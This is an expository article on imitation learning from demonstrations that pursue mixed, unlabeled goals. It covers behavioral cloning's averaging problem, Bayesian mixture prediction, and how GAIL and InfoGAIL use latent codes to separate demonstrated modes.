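# Learning from demonstrations with mixed, unlabeled goals: does the imitator infer the goal?

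## Demonstrations that pursue different goals

Imitation learning trains a machine to perform a task using recordings of someone who already performs it well. It suits tasks that people can do more easily than they can describe in a program, such as driving a car or tying a knot. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as a setting in which a learner approximates the policy of one or more proficient agents, using data they supply about their behavior. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each observation. The model being trained is the imitator, or student, and the people or programs that produced the recordings are the demonstrators.

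Behavioral cloning is the most direct form of imitation learning. The data are pairs of an observation o and the action a that a demonstrator took in response. The student is a function F, usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters to minimize the total error between F(o) and a over all recorded pairs. This is supervised learning, the same procedure that fits an image classifier to labeled photographs. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, contrast behavioral cloning with inverse reinforcement learning, which is meant to recover the hidden objective behind the behavior. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as the difference between how an expert solves a task and why the expert behaves that way. The training objective in behavioral cloning covers only the how, but researchers disagree about whether the student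 also learns some of the why.

Cloning makes most sense when the observation fully explains the action, so that some function E exists with a = E(o). Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) point out in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* that this assumption fails when a driver approaches an intersection, because the camera image does not show where the driver wants to go and the same image can precede a left or right turn. They write a = E(o, h), where h is the driver's internal state, including intentions, goals and prior knowledge. If someone records a useful part of h, the student can receive it as an extra input. In their simulator, the driver pressed a button to indicate each coming turn. The student that received these commands completed 88% of its test drives in the training town, against 20% for a student trained without them.

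Often nobody labels the goal of each demonstration. Tamar, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2018), in *Imitation Learning from Visual Data with Multiple Intentions*, observe that teachers work more efficiently when they can demonstrate many tasks without careful set-up and labeling, while standard methods assume demonstrations of a single task. Osa and colleagues likewise note that many methods implicitly assume a single expert. The harder case is a set of mixed demonstrations, which pursue different goals and have been pooled without goal labels. Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, formalize this case as data from k expert policies, each optimizing a different reward function, where k may be unknown.

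### Goal, route, style and skill

Demonstrators can differ in their goals and in the routes they take to them. A goal is the outcome a demonstrator is trying to bring about. In one environment that Hausman and colleagues built, a simulated arm reaches for one of several targets, and demonstrations that end at different targets have different goals. A route is a way of reaching an outcome, and one outcome may have many routes. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ball lying next to a cup. A person who wants the ball in the cup can place, toss or bounce it in.

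Style covers personal habits that change neither the goal nor the route, such as driving fast or keeping close to one side of the lane. Skill is how well the execution matches the intention. A novice and an expert may intend the same turn, but the novice cuts the corner. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) attribute the variability of human demonstrations to habits, levels of expertise and preferences for different strategies, which correspond roughly to style, skill and route. They add that the same person may make different decisions in the same situation.

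None of these causes is labeled in the data. The student receives a spread of actions for the same observation, and sometimes the spread falls into separate clumps. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) calls these clumps modes. It defines them as a finite number of sets that contain the demonstrated actions for an observation, where the smallest distance between any two sets is greater than zero. The definition does not depend on why the sets exist. Two modes may reflect two goals, two routes to one goal, or two styles, so a student that reproduces both has not necessarily learned anything about goals.

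The distinction between goal and route also depends on the length of behavior being studied. *IDIL* (2024) describes a task in which a person must visit several landmarks in any order. Two people who choose different orders have the same goal over the whole task and differ only in route. But if we study only their next ten steps, the landmark each person is walking toward can count as that person's goal.

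### The corridor and the averaging student

In a simple example, demonstrators walk down a corridor to a junction with a left exit, a right exit and a wall between them. Half of them want the left exit and half want the right, and the recordings do not state who wanted which. At each of three steps before the junction, a demonstrator drifts toward the side of their preferred exit with probability 0.8 and toward the other side with probability 0.2. At the junction, all of them are back in the center cell and the observation is the same for everyone, so only the record of the earlier steps shows how each one drifted.

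Let −1 stand for a left turn, +1 for a right turn and 0 for straight ahead. Suppose that the student sees only the current cell, outputs a single number x, and pays the squared difference between x and the recorded action. Its expected error at the junction is

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1.

The average error is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 1. Always turning left gives an average error of 2, because the error is 0 for half of the demonstrations and 4 for the other half. Training therefore pushes the student toward walking straight ahead into the wall, which no demonstrator did. An uneven split does not help much, since with 70% of demonstrators going left, the best single number is −0.4, which still corresponds to neither exit.

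The action with the least squared error is the mean of the demonstrated actions, and the mean of well-separated modes usually belongs to none of them. Datres and colleagues tested this on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 modes. Each student saw one image and had to output a complete path of 60 steps. The student that predicted a single path followed the invalid average on all four tasks and never succeeded. It also scored zero on a tissue-grasping task with two demonstrated modes, using a physical surgical robot.

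A student can avoid the wall by predicting probabilities instead of one number. In the corridor it would give each exit a probability of 0.5 and then draw one at random. This fixes the averaging without requiring the student to know what any demonstrator wanted. Codevilla and colleagues describe the same problem in driving, where a student that had learned to turn without collisions would still choose arbitrarily at each intersection. A student can also stay off the wall without keeping every mode. One of the models that Datres and colleagues trained collapsed to a single way of grasping and still succeeded 85% of the time. Similarly, if either exit counts as a success, a corridor student that always goes left would look as competent as one that uses both exits.

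An imitator can also switch back and forth between options instead of averaging them. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a road-following network with 45 output units for direction, each standing for a different curvature. The vehicle followed the most active unit. At a fork, the network might output two widely different directions, one for each branch, and this often led to oscillation between them. Pomerleau trained the network on simulated road images, not on drivers with different destinations, so the example shows the effect of an ambiguous scene more than the effect of mixed goals. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) provides a closer example, comparing several cloning methods on mixed, unlabeled data. In a task of pushing two blocks into two bins, some of the methods kept switching between modes and did not finish.

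Averaging may do harm less often in practice than the corridor example suggests. Codevilla and colleagues trained with a squared error, yet their student without commands drove 5.76 km between infractions in the training town, compared with 2.34 km for their best commanded student. They explain that it was free to take the simpler way at each intersection. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared students that predict a distribution with students that predict one action, using the same network designs for both, and found that they performed about equally on most of 28 common benchmarks. When they replaced each action sampled from a predicted distribution with the mean of 64 samples, success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on a pushing task, from 0.99 to 0.97 on a kitchen task and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a task of hanging a tool. If these students had learned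 separate modes, the mean would have landed between them and performance should have dropped sharply.

This is probably because common benchmarks contain few modes. Datres and colleagues estimated between 1.0 and about 1.2 modes per observation in five standard simulation datasets, compared with 2.3 in the tissue grasping data over a similar stretch of 30 actions. The wall in the corridor is a real hazard, but only where clearly different actions follow the same observation. *MARS Policy* (2026) argues that even within a single task, the need for several modes is uneven and concentrates at ambiguous decision points, such as the junction in the corridor. High scores on the usual benchmarks therefore tell us little about how a student copes with mixed goals.

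### Three meanings of goal inference

Goal inference means using observed behavior to form and update a belief about which goal the behavior serves. But when researchers say that a student "infers the goal", they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not show whether the others are true.

The most modest claim is that the student predicts as if it had inferred the goal. Suppose the student receives the whole record of a walk up to the junction, and the walker has drifted left three times. If the student gives the left exit a high probability here and a low one after three drifts to the right, its predictions match those of an observer who had inferred the walker's goal. We still don't know how the student computes these probabilities. Three drifts, each left or right, produce only eight histories, and a table listing how often each history ended at the left exit would predict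 just as well.

A stronger claim is that the student has an internal variable that tracks the goal. This might be a pattern of activity in a neural network, or a latent code, which is an unlabeled variable that the designer gives to the policy and that acquires its meaning during training. Researchers can test the claim by checking whether the variable differs between left-goers and right-goers, and whether changing it by hand changes the exit the student takes. A variable that tracks only walking speed would fail both tests, even if it helped the student predict other details of the walk.

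The most demanding claim is that the student can pursue the goal when circumstances change. Suppose someone blocks the left passage and opens a detour that starts on the right and loops around to the left exit. A student that pursues the exit will take the detour, but one that has learned only that certain walkers turn left at the junction will walk into the barrier, however accurately it identifies those walkers.

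Codevilla and colleagues found that a student can have information about a goal and still fail to act on it. They gave one student an exact vector pointing to the destination throughout training and testing. It completed 24% of its drives in the training town, hardly more than the 20% completed by a student given no information about the destination, and it eventually veered off the road to take a shortcut. Conversely, a student that receives the goal as an input and reaches it has shown that it can pursue a goal, but it has not inferred one.

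### Unseen goals and the three views

Changed circumstances include unseen goals, which are goals absent from training. The term covers three situations of very different difficulty. Suppose the corridor has a second entrance, and every recorded walker who used it went to the right exit. Going from that entrance to the left exit is a new start-goal pair, since the training data contain both the entrance and the left exit but never together. Stopping at a door halfway along the corridor, which all demonstrators walked past, is a new outcome in a known environment. Leaving by an exit in a different building is an outcome in a new environment, where the student must also cope with unfamiliar observations.

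In their driving experiments, Codevilla and colleagues tested students on 50 pairs of start and destination in the training town and 50 in a town not used in training. Their best student's success rate fell from 88% in the training town to 64% in the new one. The success rate of a version trained without artificially varied images fell from 80% to zero. Both students received a command at every intersection, so neither had to work out where to go. A student that must infer an unseen goal from someone's behavior has to do that as well as handle unfamiliar surroundings.

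There are three main views of how mixed demonstrations affect a student. The first is that the student must infer the goal to predict accurately, because earlier behavior contains evidence about the goal and a student that ignores this evidence will predict later actions less well than it could. The second is that the student separates goals only if its training objective rewards the separation. Li and colleagues' InfoGAIL method does this by rewarding behavior that reveals the latent code. The third is that the goal doesn't need to be inferred because it can be taken from the outcome. Lynch and colleagues took this approach when they cut windows from unlabeled recordings of people playing with a robot and used the last state of each window as its goal.

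## The view that accurate prediction forces goal inference

The argument that prediction forces goal inference starts from how the student is scored. Suppose the student gives a probability to each possible action and is scored by log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the demonstrator took. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, one bit if it was 0.5 and two bits if it was 0.25. The average loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the true frequencies of the actions, given everything the student can see. The demonstrator's earlier actions are evidence about the goal, so a student that ignores them has a higher average loss than necessary.

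Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) made the general form of this argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. In meta-learning, a network trains on many short episodes, each with a different hidden task, and has to adapt within the episode. They argued that a network that fully minimizes its loss on such data is Bayes-optimal, meaning that its predictions match those of an observer who updates a belief about the hidden task by Bayes' rule. Mixed demonstrations fit this description if we treat the goal as the hidden task.

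### The best predictor of mixed demonstrations

Let O be the current observation, R the record of earlier observations and actions, G the demonstrator's goal and A the next action. Assume that each demonstrator keeps one goal throughout and chooses each action from the current observation and the goal alone. The rules of probability then give

P(A | O, R) = Σ P(G | O, R) × P(A | O, G), summed over all goals G.

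The last factor is the policy of demonstrators who pursue goal G, and the factor before it is the belief that this demonstrator pursues G. The best predictor, called the Bayesian mixture predictor, therefore averages the policies, weighting each by the belief that the demonstrator pursues the corresponding goal.

After each action, the belief is updated by multiplying each goal's probability by the probability that its policy gave to that action, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the corridor, left-goers are four times as likely as right-goers to drift left (0.8 against 0.2), so each left drift multiplies the odds on "left" by four. Starting from 1 to 1, three left drifts in a row raise the odds to 4, 16 and then 64 to 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.8, 0.94 and 0.985. A right drift divides the odds by four, so a walker who drifts left, right and left reaches the junction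 with odds of 4 to 1 on "left".

No other predictor does as well on average as the Bayesian one. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) write the expected loss of any predictor as the Bayesian predictor's loss plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. Training can therefore push a student toward the Bayesian mixture without goal labels. Feder and Urbanke note that a predictor can still beat the Bayesian one on particular sequences, though not in expectation. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* describes transformers (networks that read a whole sequence and predict its next item) that occasionally do so on a fixed batch of 1,024 test sequences.

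When demonstrations are labeled by goal, an engineer can build the same inference explicitly. *GRAIL* (2026) trains a separate imitation policy for each candidate goal, scores a new trajectory against every policy and picks the goal that explains it best. Nobody can sort mixed, unlabeled demonstrations by goal beforehand, but if the argument is right, a single imitator trained on all of them must still end up predicting as if they had been sorted.

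In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) apply the reasoning to recorded experts. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which opens the right box. A model without that information gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert opens box 1, the model can predict with certainty that the prize is inside, having recovered the expert's hidden information from one action. This works when the expert chooses the box, but the paper is mainly about what goes wrong when the model chooses it.

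The argument also does not depend on log loss. Suppose the corridor student again outputs a single number at the junction and is scored by squared error, but now sees the three drifts. Its best output is −0.97 after three left drifts and −0.6 after two left drifts and one right. Using the record lowers its average squared error from 1 to about 0.34, but to do this it only has to learn the average action for each history.

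### What the record is worth in bits

A student that sees only the current observation can do no better than H(A | O), the entropy of the action given the observation. This is the conditional ambiguity, the uncertainty about the demonstrator's action that remains once the observation is known. A student that also uses the record can get down to H(A | O, R). The difference is the conditional mutual information

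I(A; R | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, R),

which measures, in bits per prediction, how strongly the data reward the use of history.

The saving has a ceiling. If the demonstrator's action depends only on the observation and the goal, then the record would add nothing for someone who already knew the goal, so I(A; R | O, G) = 0. Knowing both the record and the goal is therefore worth exactly as much as knowing the goal, and knowing the record alone can't be worth more:

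I(A; R | O) ≤ I(A; R, G | O) = I(A; G | O) + I(A; R | O, G) = I(A; G | O).

At the corridor junction, half of the demonstrators turn left and half turn right, so a student that sees only the current cell has an average prediction loss of 1 bit. The goal determines the exit, so inferring it could reduce this loss by at most 1 bit, to zero.

To find out how much of that bit the drifts recover, we need the chance of each history. A left-goer drifts left three times with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a right-goer with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so this history makes up ½(0.512 + 0.008) = 26% of walks. Three right drifts make up another 26%. In these walks the belief in the likelier exit is 0.512/0.520 = 0.985, and the remaining entropy is

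−0.985 log₂ 0.985 − 0.015 log₂ 0.015 ≈ 0.115 bits.

The other 48% of walks contain two drifts one way and one the other. The belief in the likelier exit is then 0.8, which leaves 0.722 bits. The average loss is

0.52 × 0.115 + 0.48 × 0.722 ≈ 0.41 bits.

Using the record therefore saves about 0.59 bits. A student who saw only one drift would save 0.28 bits, and one who saw two would save 0.46. More drifts would bring the saving closer to 1 bit, although each would add less than the one before.

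A saving of 0.59 bits is large for a single decision, but training averages the loss over whole trajectories. If the recording were 1,000 steps long and the junction were the only place where the record helped, the saving would be about 0.0006 bits per step. Feder and Urbanke describe their largest transformers as close to Bayes with gaps below 0.01 bits per step. By that standard, a student could ignore goals on such recordings and still count as near-optimal, so we could learn little from its average loss about how it behaves at the junction.

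The ceiling also disappears if demonstrators have habits that persist. If everyone wants the left exit but each person tends to repeat their last movement, the goal can't explain any differences between them, but the record still helps predict the next step. When researchers give a student memory and its loss drops, the drop measures how much the record helps prediction, and part of that may come from momentum, style or skill.

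### When the pressure vanishes

A student may have no reason to use history if the current observation already reveals the goal. If the left-goers wore red coats, the student could predict the likely exit from the coat and would gain nothing from remembering the drifts. It would still have to learn that red coats go with left turns, but it would not have to infer anything from behavior. Ortega and colleagues (2021) note that observations are often rich enough to identify the task implicitly. A weaker version of this is common in physical tasks. A robot arm's position halfway toward a cup shows where it is going. Position does not reveal the goal in the corridor, because everyone returns to the same cell.

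A learner without memory cannot use earlier steps to infer the goal, even when doing so would improve its predictions. Many behavioral cloning systems act on the current image only, and the best they can do at the junction is predict 0.5 for each exit. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the target of behavioral cloning as the expert's rule averaged over whatever the learner cannot see, given what it can see. A learner that also receives the previous step therefore has a different target and, even with perfect training, would learn a different policy from the same recordings.

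The averaging also has no effect when the expert's rule is the same for every value of the hidden variable. Suppose some left-goers want to catch a bus outside the left exit and others want to buy bread there. If both groups walk identically inside the corridor, I(A; G | O) is zero at every step even though their goals differ, and a student can't learn to tell them apart from the recordings, however much memory or training it has.

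Finally, the policies may differ at the junction while the record before it gives no information about the goal. If every demonstrator drifted left or right with probability 0.5, whatever their goal, the belief would stay at 0.5 until the turn. A student with perfect memory would then incur the same one-bit loss as a student with no memory. The turn would reveal the goal, but too late to help predict the turn.

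Feder and Urbanke tested something close to this last case. They generated sequences of symbols and measured how well a transformer predicted the next symbol when the current one had just appeared for the first time, so the sequence had not yet shown what tends to follow it. In one type of sequence, what follows one symbol gives information about what follows the others. The transformer used this information, and in one setting its predictions after 64 symbols beat a uniform guess by 0.793 bits. In another type, the earlier symbols give no such information, and the transformer's predictions were nearly uniform, with a gain below 0.0005 bits.

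### Trained networks compared with exact Bayes

This argument applies to the best possible imitator, and training may not produce one. Researchers have therefore built small problems in which they can calculate the Bayesian prediction exactly and compare it with a trained network's.

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the next action of an unlabeled agent in a grid world. In their simplest experiment, each agent had its own fixed probabilities of moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. The network trained on 1,000 agents and saw between zero and ten earlier observation–action pairs from each. Its predictions closely matched those of exact Bayesian inference. When the researchers tested the network on a different population, whose agents were more or less predictable than those in training, its errors were also close to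 those of a Bayesian observer with the wrong starting assumptions.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the 2019 argument more broadly. They used ten prediction tasks, such as guessing the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and four tasks of choosing between two slot machines. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had new hidden parameters. They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a memory from step to step, ten times on each task. The networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the exact solutions, and training runs that differed early on converged to the same behavior. The prediction tasks are the most relevant to cloning, because in the slot-machine tasks the networks were trained to maximize reward.

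Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memory states with the states of the Bayesian predictor. They fitted maps in both directions and checked whether the mapped states still produced the right outputs. The Bayesian predictor could simulate the network very well, but the reverse did not always hold. They suspect that the network keeps distinctions that the Bayesian predictor discards. For a coin of unknown bias, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads support the same belief, but the network may store them differently. In the corridor, a student might likewise keep separate memories of left-right-left and right-left-left, even though both justify a belief of 0.8, since log loss does not penalize keeping them separate.

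Being able to read a belief out of a network's memory is also weaker evidence than it looks that the network uses that belief. In the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks had states that mapped closely onto the Bayesian ones. Mikulik and colleagues think this happens because a large random network sends almost every history to a different state, which preserves the information without organizing it. If so, an outside program could decode a walker's likely exit from a network that had never learned to use that information.

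The transformers that Feder and Urbanke trained came just as close on a problem that matches the corridor's drifts. They trained one transformer on sequences from coins that land on 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.8, half of each, and another on coins with any bias between 0 and 1. When both were tested on coins of the first type, the first transformer's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For two exact Bayesian predictors with the same background knowledge, the difference was 2.290 bits. The first transformer had learned that there were only two kinds of coin, just as a corridor student can learn that there are only two kinds of walker.

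The transformer and the Bayesian predictor also made similar mistakes. In one test, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbol labels without signalling the change, so both predictors kept applying a structure that no longer fitted. In one version of this test, the theoretical excess loss was 2.237 bits per symbol and the transformer's was 2.309. In another test, the source changed partway through the sequence. The source had never changed in training, so the Bayesian predictor kept treating the old evidence as relevant and adapted slowly. The transformer adapted at almost the same rate. A corridor student trained only on people who keep their goals should therefore be slow to adjust when someone changes goals.

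Other results in the same study show that a small network can fail to learn the best predictor. In the hardest case, each symbol stood for a hidden pair of values, and the assignment of symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the loss of exact Bayes was 0.0378 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew everything about the source. By the same measure, two-layer transformers had excess losses of 0.1430 and 0.1335 bits in two training runs, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignored the hidden pairs. Eight-layer transformers, trained on the same data source but with more training, came close to exact Bayes, at 0.0402 and 0.0397 bits.

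None of these experiments used human demonstrations. Mikulik and colleagues say that their result covers cases where the network can represent the optimal solution and training converges to it, and that either condition may fail on more complex problems. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, was more skeptical and wrote in 2020 that analytically solvable tasks "seem fundamentally different from problems of real significance." This limits what we can conclude about robots, but the experiments show that ordinary training can bring a network very close to the mixture predictor when the hidden variable is simple enough.

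### Prediction without a notion of an exit

A student that has converged on the mixture predictor predicts as if it had inferred the goal. The stronger claim is that it must also contain a belief about the goal. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) credits earlier work with showing that transformers which minimize next-token loss must internally represent the probabilities of the entire future sequence. Something close to this must hold for a recurrent network that discards the record as it goes, because its memory has to contain whatever information later predictions depend on. But a transformer can reread the record at every step, so low loss alone does not require it to compute early in the walk what it will need only at the junction.

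Experiments nevertheless find such beliefs in transformers. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on sequences generated by two simple simulated agents that responded to each other's outputs. Each agent had a hidden memory state, and an ideal observer would keep a belief about both states. A linear readout of the transformer's activity recovered these beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, the transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the Bayesian prediction for the new belief. This is good evidence that the transformer used the belief to make its predictions, although the intervention did not work for every process they tried.

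But even a belief that the network uses need not be about a goal. The corridor student can achieve the minimum loss of 0.41 bits just by counting. It subtracts right drifts from left drifts, turns left with probability 0.985 if the result is +3 and 0.8 if it is +1, and does the reverse for negative results. The count determines the belief in "left" exactly, so a researcher could find that belief in the student's activity and change which way the student turned by changing the count. The student would pass all of these tests without any notion of an exit.

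This is mathematically possible because the mixture formula does not restrict what G is. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) breaks optimal prediction into a probability for each hidden state and a map from each hidden state to the next item in the sequence. Neither part involves an outcome that anyone wants. Every equation in the derivation still holds if we replace "goal" with "walking style". The network that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained matched Bayesian inference even about randomly moving agents, which had no goals.

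In a related result, Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process that produces two parallel streams of data can be described as two agents responding to each other, whether or not two agents produced the data. Such a description may be accurate and useful, but its fit does not show that the data came from agents, much less from agents pursuing goals.

The counting rule works less well when the demonstrations are more varied. Suppose the recordings covered many buildings, and the route to a walker's intended exit began with a left turn in some and a right turn in others. "Drifted left, so turn left" would then predict badly, while a summary such as "heading for the street exit" would work in every building. The loss would therefore favor a variable that stays the same when the route changes, which is closer to what we mean by a goal. But a large enough network could still learn a separate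 rule for each building it had seen, so low loss on those buildings would not show that it had inferred the goal.

Rabinowitz and colleagues provide some evidence from grid worlds in which they placed walls, objects and agents at random. In such varied settings, a tendency to move left would poorly predict what an agent with a favorite object would do next. They report that their network learned to infer the goals of agents that planned their routes, and how those agents balanced costs against rewards. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) accepts that the network reproduced inferences about goals and costs, but argues that capturing human theory of mind probably still requires built-in assumptions about rational action. Besides actions, the network could predict which objects an agent would go on to consume. Training on those predictions rewards it directly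 for predicting outcomes, which behavioral cloning does not do.

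## The view that imitators must be paid to separate goals

The argument from prediction applies to a student that can use the record of earlier steps. In two papers from 2017, the student receives only a recent observation and a latent code. Li and colleagues argue that this student could ignore the code, because ordinary training doesn't reward it for keeping different kinds of behavior apart. Hausman and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time, and both groups add a reward for behavior that reveals the code. Their argument depends on the training method they extended, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

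### How GAIL trains a student

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) presents GAIL, a method designed to avoid a weakness of behavioral cloning. An imitator trained by cloning makes small errors that lead it into situations missing from the demonstrations, where it makes larger errors. GAIL lets the imitator act in the environment during training and compares its behavior with the demonstrations.

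The method trains two networks, the policy and a discriminator. The discriminator receives one pair of observation and action and outputs D(o, a), the estimated probability that the pair came from the student and not from a demonstrator. In each round, the student first acts in the environment and produces new trajectories. The discriminator then trains on a mixture of student pairs and recorded pairs, so that it gets better at telling them apart. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make log D(o, a) smaller over whole trajectories, which moves the student toward behavior that the discriminator takes for a demonstrator's. The policy minimizes, and the discriminator maximizes,

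E_student[log D(o, a)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(o, a))] − λH(π).

E is an average over the student's pairs or the demonstrators' pairs. H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, and λ sets the size of the bonus for randomness. If the discriminator is as good as possible, the first two terms measure the distance between the frequencies of pairs in the student's behavior and in the demonstrators', with later steps counting for less. The distance is smallest when the frequencies are identical.

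### Why nothing rewards the code

Ho and Ermon use an earlier theorem that each achievable set of state-action pair frequencies belongs to exactly one memoryless policy. The average of two achievable sets is also achievable, so a single memoryless policy can exactly reproduce the pooled frequencies of demonstrators who go left and those who go right, if the observation contains the full state of the environment.

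In the corridor, this policy takes each exit with probability 0.5. Of the demonstrators who drift left three times, 98.5% leave by the left exit, compared with only half of the student's walks that begin with the same three drifts. The discriminator can't detect this difference because it receives each drift and each turn as a separate pair, and every pair occurs as often in the student's walks as in the demonstrations.

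Suppose the designer now gives the student a code with two values. A student that ignores the code and one that uses it to choose the exit both match the demonstrators perfectly, but the second gets a smaller bonus for randomness because its actions are more predictable once the code is known. GAIL therefore doesn't reward using the code and, if λ is above zero, slightly favors ignoring it.

### A reward for a recognizable code

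InfoGAIL, the method of Li and colleagues, draws a code c at the start of each rollout, meaning one run of the student through the environment, and keeps it fixed until the end. The designer chooses the number of codes and their probabilities before training. The method then rewards mutual information between the code and the trajectory τ:

I(c; τ) = H(c) − H(c | τ).

This is the number of bits that an observer would learn about the code by watching the student. Calculating it requires the true probability of each code given a trajectory, which is hard to obtain. InfoGAIL therefore trains a third network, the recognizer Q, to guess the code, and rewards a lower bound:

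L = E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ).

Hausman and colleagues show that the gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the recognizer's. Training the recognizer closes the gap, and training the policy raises the information itself. With two equally likely codes, H(c) is 1 bit. If the corridor student ignores its code, the recognizer can do no better than give each code a probability of 0.5, so the bound is −1 + 1 = 0 bits. If the code fixes the exit and the recognizer has learned which code goes with which exit, the bound is 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

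The full objective is

E_student[log D(o, a)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(o, a))] − λ₁L − λ₂H(π).

The policy and the recognizer minimize it and the discriminator maximizes it. The first two terms pull the student's behavior toward the demonstrations, the third rewards a recognizable code with weight λ₁, and the fourth is GAIL's bonus for randomness. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of codes from their prior probabilities.
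2. Run the student once with each code.
3. Take equal numbers of pairs from these runs and from the demonstrations, and train the discriminator to tell them apart.
4. Train the recognizer to name the code behind each of the student's pairs.
5. Adjust the policy so that the discriminator is wrong more often and the recognizer is right more often.

Step 4 uses only the student's own behavior, so the information term doesn't measure anything about the demonstrators. A student that walked in circles for one code and stood still for the other would satisfy this term just as well. Only the discriminator ties the codes to demonstrated behavior.

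That tie is loose because Li and colleagues found that processing whole trajectories took too much computation, so they gave the recognizer single observation-action pairs, Q(c | o, a), as they did the discriminator. At the first drift in the corridor, a faithful student would go left 80% of the time with one code and 20% with the other, which reveals 0.28 bits about the code. A student that always drifts left with one code and always right with the other reveals a full bit. Half of its first drifts still go left overall, so the discriminator does not penalize the exaggeration. The same student could even take the right exit every time it drifts left. Each pair would still occur at the right frequency and reveal the code, although very few demonstrators walked that way. The objective rewards the student for separating its behavior at each step, but does not require the steps to fit together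 as they did in the recordings.

### Circles and overtaking cars

Li and colleagues first tested InfoGAIL on a point moving through a plane at constant speed. The demonstrations traced three kinds of circular path. The student's input was its last five positions, and its output was a direction. Students trained by cloning, GAIL and InfoGAIL had the same network and a code with three values, but only InfoGAIL rewarded the use of the code. The cloned student drifted away from the circles. The GAIL student drew circles but did not separate the three kinds, while the InfoGAIL student drew a different kind for each code value. The comparison isolates the effect of the reward well, but the published evidence is a picture of the paths, with no measured score.

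The second test used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with two sets of human driving demonstrations. In one, the driver took a turn on the inside or the outside lane. In the other, the driver passed a car on the left or the right, which may be a difference in route rather than goal. There were 80 demonstrations of 100 frames each, and the student had two equally likely codes. It received camera images, its speed, its last two actions and the damage to the car. It also received a constant reward for each step it stayed on the road. Training started from a cloned policy that often crashed and did not separate the modes. By the end, the student passed on the left with one code and on the right with the other, with a few exceptions.

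To check whether the codes matched the human modes, the researchers ran the recognizer on the demonstrators' pairs. It assigned 81.9% of the passing pairs to the correct side, compared with 50% for guessing, 55.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method, and 61.7% for a method based on principal components. A convolutional network trained with the correct labels reached 90.8%. On the turning task, the recognizer was right about almost all pairs. These results are good evidence that the codes separate the human modes, because the recognizer was trained on the student's driving and never received labels for human driving. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, because a single frame from before the maneuver may not show which side the driver will choose.

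On the passing task, the car trained with GAIL passed on the right and then, once ahead, swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which checks only single state-action pairs, so the student has to match most of the pairs but not any complete trajectory. The recordings often show the car ahead of the other car and on its left, and the swerve produces such pairs without a pass on the left. The corridor student can drift left and exit right for the same reason.

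In the driving experiment, the policy's steering followed a bell curve of fixed width, so it needed the code to produce separate peaks for left and right. Using the code should therefore have improved the match with the demonstrations even under plain GAIL. The GAIL student had the code but still failed to separate the modes, which suggests that the extra reward helped training find the better solution.

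In the paper's test of driving distance, a policy labeled "InfoGAIL" averaged 1,226.68, against 914.45 for GAIL, 701.83 for cloning and 1,203.51 for the human driver. None of these policies had a latent code, so the results are not evidence about separating goals. The gains over GAIL came from other changes, including a reward for speed, a different discriminator loss and a store of past rollouts.

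### Demonstrations with different targets

Hausman and colleagues call their code an intention and derive the same reward differently. They want a policy whose actions vary widely when the intention is unknown but are predictable once it is known, so they reward the entropy of the actions in the first case minus their entropy in the second. This difference is the mutual information between action and intention. As in InfoGAIL, the reward comes from a network that predicts the intention from a single state-action pair. They also shuffled the recorded pairs before training, which removed all information about order, so their policy could not have learned to infer a goal from earlier steps.

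Their simulated tasks include clearly different goals, such as different targets for an arm to reach. With two targets and no reward for using the code, the arm went to the same target whatever the code was. With the reward, the two codes began to separate after about 1,000 training iterations, and each came to stand for one target. With four targets, the unrewarded student reached only two, while a rewarded student with four codes reached all four. The researchers also tried a continuous code between −1 and 1, so that the designer would not have to choose the number of codes. With this code, the student reached both targets in the simpler task but only two of the four in the harder one.

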